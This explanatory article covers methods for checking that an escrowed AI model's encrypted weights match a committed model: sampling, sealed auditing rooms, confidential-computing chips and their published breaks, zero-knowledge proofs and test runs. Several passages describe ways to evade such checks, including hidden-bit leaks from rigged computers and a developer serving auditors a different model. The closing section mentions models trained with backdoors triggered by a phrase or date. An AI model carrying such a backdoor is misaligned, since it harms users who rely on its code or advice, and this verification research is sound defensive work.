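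A signed plaintext root establishes what data the depositor committed to, but it doesn't prove that all two million ciphertexts decrypt to that data. Sampling can show that most of them do, but checking every one requires either a sealed machine or a cryptographic proof.

### A machine that checks every shard

The sealed machine can decrypt and check every shard the same way it checks a sampled one. After the last shard, it rebuilds both roots and outputs "pass" or "fail". At 2 GB a second, checking 2 TB takes about 17 minutes. A full check is certain to find even one defective shard, which no sample of practical size can guarantee.

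The obstacle is that the depositor must trust the machine with the whole model in readable form. A leak from this machine would expose all of the weights, compared with 0.023% for a machine that decrypts only 459 shards.

The custodians don't need to decrypt anything for a full check. The depositor can give the machine its own copy of the weights, along with the salts, nonces, shard keys and the random numbers it used to wrap those keys. The machine then repeats the encryption and checks that the result matches the committed ciphertext. In the earlier toy example, the depositor would supply the shard key, 10, and its random number, 3, and the machine would recompute the two parts of the wrapped key, 64 and 61. Encryption with the same inputs always gives the same output, so a match means that a working quorum would recover exactly these weights.

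This version has two advantages. The custodians never unlock all two million keys at once, and the machine can be in the depositor's own building, where the weights already are. This version doesn't test the custodians' key shares, but they can test those separately on numbers from a public beacon.

The auditor now has to trust the output of a machine in the depositor's building, and the depositor has to trust that the auditor hasn't rigged the machine to leak the weights.

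### Confidential computing and its breaks

The cheapest candidate is a server with confidential-computing chips. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, the confidential-computing features of Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware are meant to protect the data and computation of people who use servers they don't control. The chip encrypts the program's memory and uses a secret attestation key it holds to sign a statement about the program it is running. An auditor in another country could check the signature and conclude that the agreed program produced the "pass".

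In October 2025, researchers showed how to read such a machine's secrets by placing a device between its processor and its memory. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The chips encrypt the memory traffic, but the encryption is deterministic, so identical data can produce identical ciphertext, and an observer can look for repeats (SC Media). The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD systems, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. With those keys, they could also defeat Nvidia's protection for AI chips and run AI programs outside it. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix.

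The attack requires physical access to the machine, as SecurityWeek points out. This may be less reassuring for an escrow than for a company renting a server in a guarded data centre, because the escrow's host could have physical access for months and a strong motive to use it. A custodian state hosting the machine could try to read the whole model, while a depositor hosting it could use a stolen attestation key to sign a false "pass".

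A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists earlier breaks, including CacheWarp in 2023, which defeated one of AMD's protections using software alone, and HyperTheft in 2024, which extracted model weights.

Even if nobody breaks the chips, a beneficiary that wants an escrow because of American export controls may not want to rely on signatures from Intel, AMD or Nvidia, which are all American companies. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang make a similar objection to proprietary hardware in international agreements. They expect chips designed specifically for verification to take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

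### Several computers that check each other

The parties can avoid trusting the same chip. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes an auditing room for rival states that want to check each other's AI use. The room contains at least three separate computers: one that the inspected party trusts, one that the inspecting party trusts, and one that a third party supplies. The computers come from different supply chains, run different software, and have no network connection to the outside.

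For an escrow, the room would work as follows.

1. The depositor sends the weights, keys and ciphertext into the room through an optical fibre. A splitter, which is simply fused glass, gives every computer the same input. One-way links prevent anything from travelling back.
2. Each computer repeats the encryption and rebuilds the roots with its own software.
3. The computers compare their results before anything leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing comes out and the parties investigate.
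4. The agreed result passes through a converter that the depositor controls. It turns the light signal into an electrical one and back into light, and sends it on at a random or fixed time, which removes messages hidden in the light or the timing. Another splitter returns a copy to the sending computer, so that the depositor can't change the result on the way out.

A false "pass" would have to get past the auditor's own computer, and a hidden message would have to get past the depositor's comparison and converter. Both parties still need to inspect the splitters and one-way links, but these are simple analog parts that they can examine under a microscope or take to a laboratory.

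Cankaya chose this arrangement because modern chips are very hard to inspect. Researchers once built a malicious circuit by changing only the chemical doping of the silicon, and it was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, but by Cankaya's account they have failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips.

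The limited output has precedents. CIVET, a system for inspecting nuclear warheads, analysed radiation readings on simple hardware with jointly developed software and showed inspectors only "go" or "no-go". TRIS did a similar job with custom circuits.

Cankaya's room also has to rerun AI computations, which takes powerful and complicated chips. Ordinary processors are fast enough for an escrow that only repeats encryption and hashing, and independent teams could each write its software in a few thousand lines.

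A rigged computer can still leak one bit to anyone watching by causing a disagreement on purpose, so Cankaya suggests an agreed limit on such faults. One bit is negligible next to the 16 trillion bits of the reference deposit, but it could answer a yes-or-no question about the model's design. The parties should be more careful about letting the machine name the shards that fail, because each shard number carries about 21 bits and a long list of invented failures could leak much more.

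Accidental faults will also happen, for example when a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. Repeating the run should resolve most of these, since the calculation has only one correct answer. If the same computer produces a different result again, its owner has to explain why.

The computers have to stay in the building after the check, because their memory may hold traces of the weights. Cankaya describes wiping them by filling all the memory with random data and then requesting random pieces of it under a time limit. Wiping takes tens of minutes for main memory and hours for solid-state drives. For three ordinary computers, it is simpler to let the depositor destroy them while the auditor watches.

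Cankaya presents the design as a draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes. It is not a tested product, but the version for an escrow could use commercially available parts.

### Proving what a ciphertext contains

With verifiable encryption, the depositor publishes a proof that each ciphertext contains the committed plaintext. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the plaintext, and the parties don't need a shared machine.

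The toy numbers from the section on key shares illustrate this, again using remainders after division by 83. The depositor wants to encrypt the number 7 under the custodians' public key, 41. It commits to 7 by publishing 33, the remainder of 4⁷. It then picks 3 at random and publishes a two-part ciphertext consisting of 64, the remainder of 4³, and 27, the remainder of 41³ × 33.

The auditor divides 27 by 33 and gets 31. If the ciphertext is honest, 31 is 41³ and 64 is 4³, so the same exponent produced both. The depositor proves this without revealing the exponent, much as the custodians prove their partial decryptions. It picks another random number, 5, and publishes 4⁵ and 41⁵, which leave 28 and 70. If the challenge is 2, it answers with 5 + 2 × 3 = 11. The auditor checks that 4¹¹ and 28 × 64² both leave 65, and that 41¹¹ and 70 × 31² both leave 40. The auditor now knows that the ciphertext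 contains the committed number but hasn't seen the 7. (A real commitment would include a random value, so that nobody could find the 7 by trying every possibility.)

This technique suits short values, but it would make a 2 TB deposit many times larger. For the weights, the depositor would use a general zero-knowledge proof. It would prove, for each shard, that it knows weights, a salt and a shard key that produce exactly that shard's plaintext commitment, encrypted shard and wrapped key. In effect, the depositor would repeat the encryption on its own computers and prove that it did so correctly.

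*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a related system for small image classifiers and recommendation systems. A developer commits to its hidden weights and data, and users can request any agreed test. The developer runs the test, publishes the result, and proves that it used the committed weights by hashing them inside the proof. One audit compared a training set of flower pictures with a copyright holder's images and cost $108. The system keeps the weights secret but reveals the model's architecture.

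### The cost per gigabyte

Proof systems break a calculation into simple equations called constraints, and the number of constraints largely determines the cost of a proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one step of SHA-256, which processes 64 bytes, takes about 7,500 constraints. They assume a graphics chip (GPU) can prove about a million constraints a second and costs $2 an hour. Their alternative, a newer hash function designed for proofs, takes about 75 constraints per step. The table uses an assumed figure of 32 bytes per step for this newer function.

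| | SHA-256 | Proof-friendly hash |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints per GB | 117 billion | 2.3 billion |
| GPU time per GB | 33 hours | 39 minutes |
| Cost per GB | $65 | $1.30 |
| Cost for 2 TB | $130,000 | $2,600 |
| Time for 2 TB on 1,024 GPUs | 2.6 days | 1.3 hours |

These figures cover only the plaintext hashes. The proof also has to cover the encryption, the ciphertext commitments and two million wrapped keys, so the total could be several times higher. AES would take a lot of computation to prove because, like SHA-256, it manipulates individual bits, which proof systems handle inefficiently. A cipher built from the proof-friendly hash would take much less.

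A company that spends far more on training a model can afford even a few hundred thousand dollars. The depositor should do the work on its own GPUs, because a rented data centre would have to process the readable weights.

The depositor has to choose the hash and cipher before preparing the deposit. Proof-friendly functions are newer than SHA-256 and have been studied less, so as a precaution the depositor could publish two Merkle roots, one computed with SHA-256 and one with a proof-friendly hash. The auditor would then check every opened shard against both roots.

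Alternatively, the depositor can prove just a random sample of the shards. At the SHA-256 price, hashing 4,605 shards inside a proof would cost about $300. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use this sample size because it has only a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing a 1% defect rate. **A sample checked this way reveals no weights**, so it uses none of the lifetime disclosure budget and can be much larger than one the auditor has to see in plaintext.

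Everybody has to trust the proof system and the program that defines what the proof should show. Some proof systems also need a secret setup, as polynomial commitments do. The system Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used can rely on a setup with more than 75 participants. Cankaya cites a survey of systems that need no such setup and should resist quantum computers, but produce larger proofs.

Like the sealed machine, a proof of correct encryption would accept junk as long as it was encrypted correctly. In principle, the depositor could also prove that the committed weights reach a certain score on a test, but such proofs are slow for language models. Cankaya reports that zkLLM, a system for proving a language model's output, took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights.

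Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a more ambitious scheme that could provide a better anchor. A developer would publish hash roots throughout training, and auditors would demand proofs that randomly chosen steps followed from the previous ones. The final root would then identify a model with a verified training history. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and their design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning. The earlier systems they describe are far from proving a full training run for a frontier model. Those systems can prove training for image models with tens of millions of weights. For language models with up to 13 billion weights, they can prove only single steps of further training that adjusts a small set of added weights.

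### Running the deposited model

A test run is the most direct way to find out whether the deposit holds the promised model. The auditor loads the deposited weights and software into a sealed machine, runs them on a set of prompts, and compares the answers with those of the model the developer serves to customers.

The auditor should collect the served answers through ordinary customer accounts so that the developer can't tell which prompts belong to the audit. Otherwise, the developer could answer the audit's prompts with the deposited model and other customers' prompts with a better one.

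A correct deposit may not reproduce the served answers word for word, because computers round as they add, so the result can depend on the order. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in an order that varies with the hardware and the number of customers they are serving at once. A tiny difference can change one word of an answer, which may then change the rest of the text.

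One remedy is to reproduce the order exactly. According to Cankaya, the developer would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights and their number format, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the last of these changes while the service is running. Cankaya demonstrated the method on a model with 4 billion weights.

The other remedy is to tolerate small differences. The machine computes how likely the deposited model was to choose each word of each served answer. If the served model is the same as the deposited one, nearly every word should be a likely choice. Cankaya points to DiFR, a similar method that can even detect that a provider has changed the number format.

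The run is fast, but the machine needs about 2 TB of memory on AI chips, which are far too complicated for both sides to inspect. Cankaya proposes pairing the chips with a small, simple computer that each party builds for itself. This computer sends the chips the prompts and compares their answers with the expected ones, which it never sends, so rigged chips can't copy them. The chips could still try to leak the weights, so they have to stay in the sealed room.

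A test run checks things that hashes can't, such as whether the manifest is correct, whether the software is complete, and whether the model performs well. But it doesn't test every shard. A defect in a rarely used expert won't show unless one of the prompts activates that expert. The machine can record which experts the prompts activated, and the auditor can add prompts for the others.

### Proofs attached to ordinary answers

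The developer could also connect the deposit with the served model without anyone loading the deposit, by attaching a proof to its ordinary answers that they came from the weights under the escrow's root. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast way to do this.

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds the products and usually applies a simple function, which this example leaves out. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 2. Neuron A has weights 1 and 2, so its output is 7. Neuron B has weights 2 and 1, so its output is 8. The final neuron has weights 3 and 1, so its output is 3×7 + 1×8 = 29.

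Now suppose a server claims that the answer is 33. It commits to a list of all the neurons' outputs, but it has to lie about an earlier output to make the last step work, for example by giving B's output as 12. The client checks the final neuron and finds that 3×7 + 12 is 33. It then picks one of the two earlier neurons at random. If it picks B, it computes 2×3 + 2 = 8 and catches the lie, but if it picks A, it finds nothing wrong.

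The test follows one random path from the output back to the input. It must reach the input because that is the only value the server can't invent. For each neuron on the path, the server reveals the weights and outputs needed to check it, with inclusion proofs from two Merkle trees, one for the model and one for this calculation.

Anchuri and colleagues compared the costs with those of zkLLM, using Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights.

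| | Path test | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce | 5.8 ms to commit, plus a few openings | 388 seconds |
| Time to check | 12 ms | 2.4 seconds |
| Size of the proof | About 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
| Reveals weights | Yes | No |

The path test is fast because it checks very little, which also makes its guarantee weak. It is meant to catch a server that runs a substantially different model and reports that model's actual internal values. In one experiment, the Llama-2-7B chat model served as the promised model and the version without chat training as the substitute. Their weights differed by only about 5%, but their internal values differed measurably in every block of layers.

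Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge internal values that would pass the check, but none succeeded in about 3.5 million path tests. They describe this as evidence that particular attacks fail, and leave full security for language models as an open problem. If a server falsifies only one neuron in a layer of 4,096, checking a single path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of detecting it.

The experiments used ordinary trained models and assumed that the commitment to the weights was correct. They didn't cover a dishonest depositor in an escrow, who chooses the committed weights and could also try to design a set that makes false answers easy to justify.

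The test also reveals weights. If the reference deposit consisted entirely of large matrices, it would have about 3,700 of them, and a path that opened one row of each would reveal about 120 MB. The lifetime cap of 10,000 shards from the earlier example would then allow about 80 tests. If the depositor had to open the whole 1 MB shard around each row, the cap would allow only two, so the tree would need smaller leaves. Doing the checks inside a sealed machine would avoid the disclosure, and Anchuri and colleagues also discuss adding zero-knowledge proofs.

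The path test is therefore more useful for routine monitoring than for accepting a deposit. It could give an early warning that the developer has started serving a different model from the one in escrow.

### What a match leaves open

Even if every shard decrypts correctly and the deposited model gives the same answers as the served one, both could contain planted behaviour. A developer, or a government behind it, could train a model to write insecure code or give bad advice when it sees a certain phrase or date. Comparing the two models wouldn't reveal this, because they would behave identically. Cankaya lists how to detect such backdoors as an open research question. Verified training wouldn't rule them out either, since the developer could hide the trigger in the training data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't protect against manipulated data.

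The beneficiary may also need software that the test didn't use. A modern AI service includes hidden instructions to the model, safety filters, search tools, and programs that let the model carry out long tasks. Without these, a model that answers every test question correctly may still be a poor replacement for the service. The beneficiary should ask for a rehearsal on its own type of hardware, without help from the depositor's staff and with no internet connection. The rehearsal would also expose any program that needs permission from the developer's server to start.

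A deposit that matches the served model in January will be out of date in March if the developer releases a new version without depositing it. The escrow agreement should set a deadline for depositing each new version, and the auditor should repeat the comparison with the served model often enough to notice a missed deadline. The treaty rules that Cankaya considers include a requirement to commit to every saved version of a model and to the software around it. A similar record would let beneficiaries see how far the deposit had fallen behind.

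### Choosing between the methods

The table assumes 1 MB shards and a depositor that can't predict the sample. The plaintext figures apply if the auditor reads the opened shards.

| Method | What it covers | Plaintext shown | Trust needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of 459 shards | Defects in at least 1% of shards, with 99% probability | 459 MB | A fair draw | The parts exist |
| Sample of 99 shards with 10% redundancy and a proximity test | Whether the beneficiary can rebuild all the weights, with 99% probability | 99 MB | A fair draw and correct test software | The parts exist, but somebody has to combine them |
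| Full check in a sealed machine | Every shard | None, unless the machine leaks | One's own computer in the room, and the simple parts around it | Draft design using available parts |
| Cryptographic proof of encryption | Every shard, or a large sample | None | The proof system and its program | Cost estimates, but no full-scale test |
| Test run in a sealed machine | Whether the model works and matches the served one, as far as the prompts reach | None, unless the machine leaks | As for the full check, plus guards around complicated AI chips | Tested on smaller models |
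| Path test on served answers | Substitution of a substantially different model | About 120 MB per answer | The assumption that forgeries are hard | Research prototype |

Only the last two methods can show by themselves which model the deposit holds. The others need the signed plaintext root from an institute that tested the model. A cautious beneficiary would want both the signature and a test run, since the signature covers every weight and the test run shows that the model works.

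If a depositor refuses to put its whole model into a machine that other governments helped to build, sampling with redundancy is the best choice, because it limits what the depositor can lose and doesn't depend on unfinished research. If the depositor has enough computing power for zero-knowledge proofs, it can replace most of the openings with proofs on a sample of several thousand shards.

Sampling is also worth doing after a full check, because it rehearses the real opening. The full check and the cryptographic proof establish that decryption should work, but they don't test whether the custodians' programs can read the files, whether the staff still know the procedure, or whether some forgotten code has expired. A rehearsal doesn't need a sample large enough to find rare defects. Ten shards would be plenty and would reveal only 10 MB.
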